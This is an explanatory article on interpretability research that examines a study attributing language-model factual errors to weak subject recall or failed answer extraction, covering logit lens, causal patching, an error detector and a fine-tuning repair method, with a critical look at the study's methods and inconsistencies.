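# Two causes of factual error in language models: weak recall of the subject and failed extraction of the answer

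## How does a language model recall a fact, and where can recall fail?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Training on large amounts of text also gives it a store of facts, so it continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Sometimes it continues such a sentence just as fluently with something false, an error researchers call a hallucination. They distinguish unfaithful hallucinations, which depart from a text the user supplied, from non-factual hallucinations, which contradict established facts.

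In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024), Lei Yu, Meng Cao, Jackie Chi Kit Cheung and Yue Dong proposed that non-factual hallucinations arise in two ways. Either the model's early layers retrieve too little about the subject of the sentence, or retrieval works and the later layers fail to select the right answer. The paper's examples come from Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model from Meta. The model completed "Mantecadas, that was created in" with Japan instead of Spain, where these small cakes come from, and "Anti Cimex, developed in" with France instead of Sweden, which the dataset lists as the country of origin.

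In both errors, the model names the wrong country, so any difference between them would be inside the model. Yu and colleagues class the Japan answer as an enrichment hallucination, in which the model lacks knowledge of the subject, and the France answer as an extraction hallucination, in which the model fails to select correctly among the things it did retrieve.

### From a prompt to a predicted word

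A stored fact has three parts: a subject (Anti Cimex), a relation (country of origin) and an object (Sweden). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the object.

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and the model revises that vector layer by layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. The running vector at a token position is its hidden state, and each layer changes it by addition:

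h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the contribution of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the contribution of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier positions and brings a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. The MLP processes each position separately and adds an output that depends on weights learned in training. A long line of work treats MLPs as a kind of memory in which the model stores facts.

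In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Anti Cimex, developed in", the last token of the name is the first position where the whole name is available. Whatever the model loads about Anti Cimex there cannot depend on "developed in", which comes later. The model therefore needs to load a lot of information about Anti Cimex, since any fact about it might be needed next.

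The output layer compares the final hidden state of the prompt's last token with a vector for every token in the vocabulary (about 32,000 in Llama-2). Each comparison yields a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A researcher can also apply the same output layer to a state or a contribution from the middle of the network, a method called the logit lens. Suppose an invented model has a three-word vocabulary and uses vectors of two numbers. The output vectors are (1, 2) for Sweden, (2, 1) for France and (−1, 0) for April. An early MLP adds (0, 1) at the last token of "Anti Cimex". Multiplying this by each output vector entry by entry and summing gives scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 67%, 24% and 9%. If the final hidden state, at the end of the prompt, is (2, 1), the scores are 4, 5 and −2, and France beats Sweden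 by 73% to 27%. Read this way, the right answer, Sweden, was present early on but was outscored by the end.

The reading is only approximate, because early layers may not encode a word in the form that the output layer decodes. The lens can then miss information that is present. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In the published version of their paper, Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest the tuned lens, a more sophisticated method, for future work.

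### Three steps of a correct recall

The two-cause claim is based on the account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023). One of the paper's examples is the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple".

1. Subject enrichment: across the early layers, MLPs add many attributes of Beats Music to the hidden state at the last token of the name.
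2. Relation propagation: information from "is owned by" reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. Attribute extraction: in the upper layers, attention heads at the last position use the relation to pull the matching attribute, Apple, out of the enriched subject state.

Geva and colleagues tested these steps mainly by disrupting them. They took 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 (the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with 48 layers) answered correctly and 1,199 that GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) answered correctly. They then stopped the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The last position therefore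 receives information about the relation before information about the subject, even when the subject comes first in the sentence.

Enrichment was measured by using the logit lens to list the 50 highest-ranking tokens in the subject's hidden state at each layer, then counting how many appear in Wikipedia passages about that subject. For Iron Man, GPT-2's list included Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark. The share of listed tokens found in the passages rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the MLP contributions to zero in ten consecutive early layers cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing the attention contributions instead cut it by less than 30%.

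The evidence on extraction is more mixed, but attention heads seem to be the usual route to the answer, though not the only one. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention contribution to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP contributions. Attention selects the answer from the subject state, where the answer's average rank was about 1,000 just before attention brought it to first place. This selection also depends on enrichment, since extraction dropped by up to half when Geva and colleagues fed attention the subject states from early layers.

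Later work supports this general account but revises some details. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe much the same sequence as the "canonical picture", but add that several mechanisms combine to produce the answer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tests on 17 models and confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT and Llama models. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs.

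Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied enrichment alone. They froze the subject's hidden state at each layer in turn, from the input upward, until the model gave the correct answer. On average, the state was sufficient for a correct answer by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, which fits early enrichment. But no single layer accounted for the enrichment, and for about four facts in five they found a second set of layers that could also produce it. Whether a model uses these backup routes in ordinary operation is unknown. If it does, "too little retrieved" need not mean that one particular part broke.

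Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied facts that change over time, using prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The year altered the subject's state, as expected from the three-step account. Information about the year also reached the last position directly, where upper-layer MLPs turned it into a preference for the right club. For facts of this kind, at least, MLPs as well as attention help select the answer.

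### Two places to fail

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their experiments show where recall happens when it works, but not whether errors arise in the same places. To study that question, Yu and colleagues reduced the three steps to two. In the enrichment step, MLPs retrieve many attributes of the subject and the model passes them on to the last position. In the extraction step, attention selects the right one. An error can come from either step, but extraction depends on enrichment. If enrichment never retrieves Spain, extraction can't select it.

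This reduction drops relation propagation as a separate step, so an error in which "developed in" never properly reaches the last position has no category of its own. It would most likely count as an extraction hallucination, because the subject's attributes are present and the wrong one comes out. Such errors may not be rare. Yu and colleagues observe that in many extraction hallucinations the model tends to ignore the relation and output something strongly associated with the subject, occasionally the subject itself. Either a lost relation or a faulty selection would produce that pattern.

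The published version of the paper mislabels one of its examples. Llama-2 completed "Vladmir Nabokov was born in" with Russia, and the paper lists this as an extraction hallucination because the dataset gives Germany. Llama-2's answer was correct, since Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg.

The logit lens can show that an answer is present in a state, but not that the output depends on that state. For that a researcher has to change the state and see what happens. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed the version of this idea that later studies of recall build on, under the name causal tracing. It takes three runs of the model:

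1. The clean run processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model loses track of what the sentence is about.
3. The restored run keeps the noise but replaces one hidden state with its saved clean value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of "Seattle" is 0.70 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The indirect effect of the restored state is 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, out of the 0.60 lost to the noise. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows which states matter for recalling the fact. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2-XL, Meng and colleagues found that noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and that restoring a single state, at layer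 15 on the last subject token, recovered 8.7 of them. At that position, MLP contributions had indirect effects of up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

Such replacements are called causal patching, and Yu and colleagues reverse the procedure to study errors. They start with a run in which the model answers wrongly, look for noise that happens to shift it towards the true answer, and then restore single states from the original run. Suppose the wrong answer, France, is four times as likely as the correct answer, Sweden, in the original run, and the two are equally likely under the noise. If restoring a single MLP output makes France twice as likely as Sweden, that output has brought back half of the error on the logarithmic scale they use. States that bring back a lot of the error are candidates for its cause.

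### Two versions of the study

The claim has two substantially different versions. Yu, Cao and colleagues presented the first in a March 2024 preprint, *Mechanisms of Non-Factual Hallucination in Language Models*. The second appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a companion volume to a leading conference on language processing.

| | March 2024 preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
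| Models | Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-J, GPT-2-XL | Llama-2-7B-chat, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
| Names for the two errors | early-site and late-site | enrichment and extraction |
| Sorting rule | whether early or late layers have the larger indirect effect | whether the true answer ranks in the top 1% of the vocabulary in some layer's MLP output for the subject |
| Application | detecting errors | repairing errors by further training |
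| Later components blamed | attention heads and MLPs | attention heads alone |

In the preprint, Yu and colleagues also track a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, through training. Early-site errors are nearly equivalent to enrichment errors, and late-site errors to extraction errors, but the two sorting rules measure different things and could place the same error in different groups. The versions also differ on which model made the opening mistake. The published version attributes "Japan" for Mantecadas to Llama-2-7B-chat, while the preprint lists the same prompt and answer under GPT-2-XL.

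The change in the last row of the table probably isn't a finding. For the preprint, Yu and colleagues patched MLP outputs at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and found that those in the upper layers contributed to errors. In the published version, they report patching results for MLPs only at the last subject token, and for attention only at the end of the prompt. These results therefore don't rule out that upper-layer MLPs at the end of the prompt contribute to errors.

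## How did the study separate the two kinds of error, and how strong is its causal evidence?

For the published version, Yu and colleagues took their questions from ParaRel, a dataset that combines facts from the public database Wikidata with handwritten sentence templates. Each template stops just before the object, as in "The mother tongue of Victor Horta is". They kept only relations that give each subject a single object, such as native language or continent, which left about 80,000 queries. The 12 relations they list contain only 9,543 entries in total, so the 80,000 queries probably include about eight wordings of each fact.

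The study scored each model on its most likely capitalised token. The answer counted as correct if that token was the beginning of the true object, and as an error otherwise. The study dropped queries where none of the model's 50 most likely tokens was capitalised. Because this rule skips uncapitalised tokens, a recorded error is not always what the model would have written. For example, if "the" is the most likely next token and "France", the first capitalised one, is only the tenth, the rule still treats "France" as the answer.

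A prompt with a single true object can also have more than one acceptable answer. ParaRel gives Wellington for "The headquarter of Strait Shipping is located in", so this rule would count "New Zealand" as wrong. For the preprint, Yu and colleagues accepted any answer that Wikidata returned, such as both "Kagawa" and "Japan" for "Marugame, located in". They don't mention this check in the published version.

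### The top-1% rule

Yu and colleagues sorted the errors by applying the logit lens to every layer's MLP output at the last subject token and noting where the true object ranked in the vocabulary. If the true object reaches the top 1% in at least one layer (rank 320 for Llama-2, 502 for Pythia and GPT-J), they assume that the model retrieved it but later failed to select it, and they class the error as an extraction hallucination. Otherwise, they class it as an enrichment hallucination.

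| | Llama-2-7B-chat | Pythia-6.9B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Errors | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Accuracy | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Enrichment share of errors | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction share of errors | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has so many enrichment errors because it has less world knowledge than newer models. The accuracy figures don't fit this explanation well, since Pythia is slightly less accurate than GPT-J but has less than half its share of enrichment errors. Alternatively, the logit lens may work less well on GPT-J's MLP outputs. It is known to work badly on GPT-Neo, an earlier model from the same developers.

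A token may also reach the top 1% in at least one layer fairly easily by luck. As a rough calculation, which is not in the study, suppose a token's rank were random and independent in each layer. The probability that it would miss the top 1% in all 32 layers of Llama-2 is 0.99^32, or 72.5%. About 27.5% of the vocabulary, or 8,800 tokens, would therefore pass the test for any given subject. With GPT-J's 28 layers, 24.5% would pass.

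This chance figure is only an illustration. Real layers are correlated, which lowers it, and it would be 1% if all layers ranked tokens identically. But common words such as country names might rank high for almost any subject, which would raise it for the kinds of object in ParaRel. Llama-2's 77.9% is far above the chance figure in any case, whereas GPT-J's 32.7% is not, so the true answer could have passed by accident in many of GPT-J's extraction errors.

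A better baseline would be other plausible answers to the same question. If Norway, Brazil and Japan also reach the top 1% for Anti Cimex, then Sweden's place there is weak evidence that the model encodes where the company comes from. The study does not include this comparison, though work from 2026 does.

The rule can also fail in the other direction. The true object reached the top 1% in some layer for the "vast majority" of correct answers, but not for all of them. Since the model still answered correctly in the remaining cases, a low rank doesn't prove that knowledge is missing.

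### Doubtful labels

Some of the study's examples of enrichment errors are weak because the prompt ends in "formed in", which a date can follow at least as naturally as a country. A model that knew the subject well might still answer with a month. Llama-2 completed "Korrespodent is formed in" with April, where the dataset expects Ukraine, and Yu and colleagues illustrate the whole category with "Mountain City Four was formed in December". In a similar case in the preprint, the model answers January for the Australian company Orica. Yu and colleagues describe such answers as often nonsensical and take them as a sign that the model lacks general knowledge of the subject.

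The lead example of an extraction error is "Vladmir Nabokov was born in Russia", a correct answer that the dataset counts as wrong because it lists Germany as his birthplace. Nabokov lived in Germany for many years, so Germany might well rank high among the attributes that a model retrieves for him. Under the top-1% rule, the error would then count as a failure to select a "true" answer that the model had found. This suggests that mislabelled facts could inflate the share of errors attributed to extraction.

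It is hard to say how common they are, because Yu and colleagues report no manual check of the labels. Place of birth, the relation in the Nabokov example, is missing from their list of 12 relations, which is supposed to be complete. The list also gives "glove" and "protein" as sample answers, although they say they kept only capitalised objects. If such queries stayed in the data and matching was case-sensitive, a model restricted to capitalised tokens could never answer them correctly.

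### Differences from layer to layer

Yu and colleagues next averaged the lens readings for each layer. At the last subject token, they measured the true object's score in each MLP output. At the end of the prompt, they measured how much higher the true object scored in each attention output than other attributes of the subject did. For these other attributes, they used the 100 tokens that scored highest in the MLP outputs.

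In early and middle layers, the MLP outputs contained a lot of information about the true object for correct answers and extraction errors, and much less for enrichment errors. Attention outputs separated the true object from the other attributes well for correct answers, but not for either kind of error.

The gap between the two kinds of error in the MLP readings follows almost directly from the sorting rule, which put the errors with a high-ranking true object in one group. The weak attention readings also follow partly from the answers being wrong. A token's final score depends on the sum of what all the layers add, so when a wrong token scores highest, the layers must have added too little to the true token or too much to the wrong one. The similarity between extraction errors and correct answers in the MLP readings is more informative, because the rule requires only that the true object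 rank in the top 1%, not that it score as high as a correct answer.

### The patching experiment

Causal patching provides a separate test. The quantity of interest is how strongly the model favours its wrong answer over the true one:

y = log( p(wrong) / p(true) )

The measure y is zero when the right and wrong answers are equally likely and positive when the model gives the wrong one a higher probability. Yu and colleagues compute y in an original run, a noisy run and a patched run. For the noisy run, they keep only noise samples that lower y. The patched run has the same noise, but one state is restored from the original run.

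In the preprint, Yu and colleagues define the indirect effect of the restored state as y in the patched run minus y in the noisy run. If noise lowers y from 11.7 to 2.3, and restoring one MLP output raises it to 3.3, that output has an indirect effect of 1.0.

The published version reports a clear difference between the groups. The largest effects came mostly from lower-layer MLPs at the last subject token for enrichment errors, and mostly from upper-layer attention at the end of the prompt for extraction errors. The study had sorted the errors using the lens, so the patching results could have disagreed with that sorting. Their agreement is the best evidence for the two causes in the published version.

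In the preprint, Yu and colleagues reversed the order and used patching to sort the errors. They averaged the indirect effects in the upper half of the layers at the end of the prompt, then subtracted the average for the lower half at the first subject token. They classed an error as early-site if the result was negative and late-site otherwise. Of Llama-2's 6,097 errors, 1,945 (31.9%) were early-site and 4,152 (68.1%) were late-site.

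Under this rule, early-site errors are expected to have large effects in early layers, so the lens provides the independent check. Lower-layer MLPs wrote roughly as much information about the true answer for late-site errors as for correct answers, and much less for early-site errors. The two methods therefore agree on average, whichever one is used to sort the errors.

Llama-2's shares of the two kinds of error look similar under the two rules, but they come from different sets of queries with different labels. Yu and colleagues don't report how often both rules put the same error in the same group, and they don't show that errors form two separate clusters. A cutoff would divide errors into two groups with different averages even if the errors varied smoothly from one extreme to the other.

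The preprint also examines how the two steps develop during training. It uses 32 saved checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model, and sorts the model's errors by patching the final checkpoint. During roughly the first half of training, the lower-layer MLPs increasingly promoted the true answer for queries the model answers correctly, and did nearly the same for late-site errors. For early-site errors, they came to work against the true answer. Upper-layer attention began to favour the true answer only after the MLPs had matured, around the 70th of 154 checkpoints, and only for queries that the final model answers correctly. This order would be expected if extraction depends on enrichment, but the order alone doesn't show that it does, and the evidence comes from one small model.

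### What restoring a state can show

The patching experiment doesn't show that enrichment errors are caused by something missing from the early MLP output. If Llama-2 lacks the knowledge that mantecadas come from Spain, adding noise to the word "Mantecadas" can't supply it. The noise can only make the subject harder for the model to identify, so that its preference for Japan fades and its output moves towards what it would give for an unknown subject. Restoring an early MLP output then brings back part of the preference for Japan, which shows only that this output promotes the wrong answer.

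The reported averages fit this reading. Yu and colleagues found that 71.1% of noise samples lowered y, on average from 11.7 to 2.3. With natural logarithms, a value of 11.7 makes the wrong answer about 120,000 times as likely as the true one. In the noisy run, which they call a "mitigation run", the average of 2.3 still makes the wrong answer about ten times as likely.

Restoring a single state also recovers only a modest part of what the noise removes. The highest mark on the scales of the published heat maps is 1.5, about a sixth of the average drop of 9.4. Similarly, when Meng and colleagues studied correct answers, restoring one MLP or attention output generally had a negligible effect. They got their clear results for these components by restoring ten layers at once.

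Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that restoring an original state in a disrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to bring a behaviour back. Testing whether the state is necessary requires putting the disrupted state into the original run. The two tests can give very different results. If a behaviour needs two components together, restoring either one alone does not bring it back, while disrupting either one breaks it.

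They also point out that a restored state carries the results of everything that came before it. In the original run, the attention output at the end of the prompt depended on all the earlier states, including the early MLP outputs at the subject. If those MLPs had caused the error, restoring the later attention output would bring the error back too, so a large effect in late attention doesn't show that the fault lies in extraction. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects just before the prediction when the model answered correctly, and called them unsurprising. Neither version of the study compares its maps of errors with maps of correct answers made in the same way.

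### Conflicting descriptions in the published version

In the published version, Yu and colleagues write that replacing a faulty state with one from a truthful run should make the model more factual. That would test necessity, but the three runs they describe do the reverse. Their formula matches neither, because it subtracts y in the original run instead of y in the noisy run. In the example above, the formula would give 3.3 − 11.7 = −8.4, and nearly all effects would be negative. The scales of their heat maps start at zero, so they probably used the preprint's definition and misprinted it.

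The noise settings conflict as well:

- The main text describes noise with three times the standard deviation of the input vectors, as in the work of Meng and colleagues. The appendix gives a standard deviation of 1.
- The main text says that they kept only noise with y below 1, so that the model prefers the true answer. A true preference requires y below 0, since at y = 1 the wrong answer is still 2.7 times as likely.
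- The appendix reports an average y of 2.3 after noise, which is impossible if every retained sample was below 1.

The appendix figures are identical to the preprint's, even though the published version uses far more queries and replaces GPT-2-XL with Pythia. The figures probably describe the earlier experiments, so the settings used for the published results are uncertain.

If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, it was very strong. Yu and colleagues explain in the preprint that they raised the noise because the usual level of about 0.15 often hardly changed the balance between the wrong and the true answer. Meng and colleagues adjusted the noise to each model and used only 0.025 for GPT-J, so a level of 1 would be 40 times as high.

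### Is noise a reliable way to disrupt a model?

Strong noise is a concern because it gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler method that replaces the subject with a similar one, for example "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". They tested both on 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. With noise, the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16, which was much weaker when subjects were swapped instead. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise.

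They suspect that noise breaks the mechanism under study as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The attention heads that copy the name normally put 58% of their attention on Mary. When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads put 26% on Mary and 21% on John. When they replaced that "John" with "Mary" instead, the heads kept their usual pattern with the names' roles switched.

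Zhang and Nanda don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks the swapping method gave the sharper peak. They recommend swapping whenever possible, and measuring effects by the difference between two answers' logits. The log ratio y is that difference, so the study of errors follows the second recommendation. But neither of its versions mentions Zhang and Nanda's criticism of noise, which appeared six months before the preprint.

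There doesn't seem to be a direct reply to that criticism. The closest thing is earlier work by Meng and colleagues, who tried other noise distributions and noise on an additional token, and found similar patterns with smaller effects. These checks suggest that the exact form of the noise matters little, but none of them swapped the subject. Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that researchers had not used noise much recently, partly because its success depends heavily on the noise level. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) avoids noise because it takes a model outside its normal range, while *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses it, with the noise scaled to each model.

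The concern extends to other kinds of patching. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common methods push internal states away from naturally occurring ones. This can be harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the model never normally uses and so produce the expected result for the wrong reason.

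In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for such cases using grammar and pronoun tasks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, including the Pythia-6.9B of the published version, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for one search method on one grammar task. The low rate in Pythia is fairly reassuring, but they did not test noise as an intervention, and their method is unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unnatural.

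Swapping subjects could also avoid the problem of missing knowledge. A researcher could take the subject state from a prompt about another Spanish food, one that Llama-2 places correctly, and insert it into "Mantecadas, that was created in". If the answer changed to Spain, that would show that the later layers can extract the right country when the subject state contains it, so the original error more likely arose in enrichment. If the model still answered Japan, that would be evidence against the enrichment explanation. Neither version of the study includes such a test.

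## Can the two kinds be recognised, detected and repaired?

Yu and colleagues defined the two kinds of error by what happens inside the model, so they also checked whether the groups differ in other ways. They used three measures:

- Association is the inner product of the subject's and an object's input vectors (multiply them entry by entry, then sum). They computed it for the true object and for the wrong one the model gave.
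- Robustness is the share of noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the true answer to the wrong one.
- Uncertainty is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens.

The published figures are averages over three models, while the preprint's are for Llama-2 alone.

| | Enrichment (published) | Extraction (published) | Early-site (preprint) | Late-site (preprint) |
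|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with true object | 0.47 | 1.17 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Association with wrong object | 0.81 | 1.69 | 0.85 | 2.03 |
| Robustness | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Uncertainty | 4.54 | 4.76 | 4.39 | 4.17 |

Enrichment errors are more robust to noise than extraction errors. In the published version, 86% of noise samples failed to move the true answer ahead of the wrong one in enrichment errors, compared with 45% in extraction errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction error the model has already retrieved the right answer and is "one step away" from selecting it. They don't report the starting gap between the two answers for each group, though, and the true answer may start out closer behind the wrong one in extraction errors, so that less noise is needed to reverse their order. Even when noise reverses the order, the error may remain, because a third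 word could still rank above both.

Extraction errors also involve stronger associations. An example from the preprint is "Toulouse is the twin city of", which a model might complete with Paris instead of Atlanta because Paris is so closely tied to Toulouse. On average, the wrong object has a stronger association than the correct one in both groups, but in the published figures its lead is larger for extraction errors (0.52) than for enrichment errors (0.34).

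In the published paper, Yu and colleagues write that the model is less certain when it makes enrichment errors, but their table shows lower entropy for those errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76). If they used natural logarithms, these values correspond to choosing among about 94 and 117 equally likely tokens. The preprint's figures for Llama-2 fit the claim, and the sentence is almost the same in both versions, so they may have carried it over without checking the new numbers. Or they may have swapped the two numbers by mistake.

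A third possibility is that they pooled the errors of all three models before averaging. GPT-J would then account for about 52% of the enrichment errors but only 16% of the extraction errors, so the comparison would partly be between GPT-J and the other models. Whatever the explanation, the gap is only 0.22 in each version and its direction reverses between them, so entropy isn't a dependable way to tell the two kinds of error apart.

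These measures would be of limited use in practice anyway. Robustness and association with the true object can be computed only if the true answer is already known. Neither version of the study tests whether the remaining two, entropy and association with the wrong object, can identify which kind a single error is.

### A detector for wrong answers

The preprint's detector predicts only whether an answer is wrong, which is easier than identifying the kind of error. Yu and colleagues built it just for GPT-2-XL, because larger models ran into memory limits.

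They used ParaRel and two sets of questions. Natural Questions contains real Google searches with annotated answers, and TruthfulQA contains questions written to elicit common falsehoods, such as "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" GPT-2-XL scored every candidate answer to each question, and the researchers labelled the result a hallucination if the most likely candidate was false.

The detector is a logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a learned weight and turns the sum into a probability. Its inputs are estimates of how much individual units in the model contributed to the log-probability of the model's own answer. The detector can't use contributions to the ratio y, which was used to study the causes, because y depends on the true answer, which isn't available in advance.

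Patching every unit separately would take thousands of runs per question. Yu and colleagues instead used a shortcut called attribution patching:

estimated effect = gradient × change in activation

The activation is the unit's value, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes as that value changes. If noise shifts a unit by 2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimated effect is 1. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the estimates for all units. The preprint's formula instead multiplies the gradient by the change in the output, but the explanation beside it describes the standard method, so the formula is probably a misprint.

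They measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which means training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every part has served as the test. They compared the detector with classifiers that use other internal signals:

| Input to the classifier | ParaRel | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hidden state | 62.1% | 56.6% | 50.4% |
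| Activations | 67.8% | 62.6% | 52.0% |
| Gradients | 68.8% | 66.1% | 53.8% |
| Gradient × activation | 68.9% | 68.3% | 60.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 69.9% | 67.4% | 53.2% |
| Estimated causal effects | 70.7% | 69.8% | 60.8% |

Random guessing scores 50%. Integrated gradients, the best alternative on ParaRel, adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

The causal estimates come first on all three datasets, but they lead the best alternative by only 0.8, 1.5 and 0.7 percentage points, and the preprint gives no margins of error. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so 0.7 points is at most about six questions. These leads are too small to support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that intervening on the model is crucial for finding the components that cause errors. Multiplying the gradient by the activation itself, which requires no intervention, does almost as well.

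It is also doubtful that the inputs are good estimates of causal effects. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution patching with real patching on 100 prompts in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, which is about half the size of GPT-2-XL, the correlation between the two was 0.006. The paper's method, which still needs a backward pass but replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified coefficient, reached 0.956 with a similar amount of computation.

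Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to how later parts of the network respond to a change. The method assumes this response is linear. The largest part of what it misses is a curvature term that grows with the square of the change, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error. The preprint's noise was unusually strong, which makes attribution patching riskier. A classifier can still use poor causal estimates to predict wrong answers if the two happen to correlate, so the accuracy figures remain valid even if the causal interpretation is wrong.

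The detector may be unable to tell effects in early layers from effects in late ones. Its input has 4,800 numbers, covering attention, MLPs and the running hidden state. That is three times the size of GPT-2-XL's hidden state, which has 1,600 numbers, so Yu and colleagues probably combined the 48 layers into one set of values for each type of component.

### Training the model to recall the answer

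For the published version, Yu and colleagues dropped the detector and developed a repair method, Mechanistic Hallucination Mitigation (MHM). It trains the model further on questions it got wrong, using both the true answer and the wrong one it gave. The method adds this loss, a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L(MHM) = − Σ log p_m(true) − Σ log( p_a(true) / p_a(wrong) )

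Here p_m is the probability of an answer when the logit lens is applied to a layer's MLP output, and p_a is the same for the layer's attention output. Each sum runs over layers 20 to 25. If an answer has several tokens, the method uses only the first.

The MLP term rewards the model for giving the true answer a higher probability in the MLP outputs. If one layer's output gives Sweden a probability of 10%, that layer adds 2.3 to the loss, and raising the probability to 50% cuts this to 0.7. The attention term rewards the model for giving the true answer a higher probability than the wrong answer in the attention outputs. If an attention output gives Sweden 10% and France 40%, it adds 1.4 to the loss. This contribution falls to zero when the two probabilities are equal and becomes negative when Sweden's is higher.

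The total loss combines this with ordinary fine-tuning:

L = L(NLL) + λ × L(MHM)

L(NLL) is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the question and its true answer, so minimising it trains the model to predict that text. λ weights the added terms. Yu and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 1.0 generally worked well and reported results for 1.0. At that setting the added terms may well dominate, because each is summed over six layers while L(NLL) is an average.

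They compared MHM with four other methods. Plain fine-tuning uses L(NLL) alone. In-context learning puts five solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. MEND trains a second network to convert the fine-tuning signal into a more targeted weight change, here in the last three MLP blocks. DoLa requires no training and adjusts the output probabilities by contrasting later layers with earlier ones.

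Effectiveness is accuracy on GPT-4-written paraphrases of the training questions. Specificity is the share of questions the model originally answered correctly that it still gets right. Each cell gives effectiveness, then specificity, in per cent. NQ stands for Natural Questions and TQA for TruthfulQA.

| | Llama-2, NQ | Llama-2, TQA | Pythia, NQ | Pythia, TQA | GPT-J, NQ | GPT-J, TQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
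| In-context examples | 27.5 / 91.7 | 36.8 / 97.9 | 22.6 / 98.5 | 28.3 / 92.0 | 13.8 / 74.9 | 30.6 / 96.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 41.8 / 82.3 | 44.1 / 96.5 | 37.9 / 89.9 | 34.7 / 96.7 | 34.4 / 86.0 | 46.0 / 92.3 |
| MEND | 39.8 / 86.9 | 33.7 / 40.5 | 34.3 / 91.8 | 25.4 / 50.4 | 36.7 / 89.2 | 33.3 / 83.7 |
| DoLa | 27.0 / 69.6 | 43.4 / 81.0 | 23.8 / 66.5 | 46.6 / 88.4 | 16.8 / 71.7 | 37.9 / 90.0 |
| MHM | 47.6 / 95.5 | 48.2 / 95.6 | 46.9 / 92.4 | 45.9 / 93.5 | 43.8 / 89.4 | 49.7 / 95.8 |

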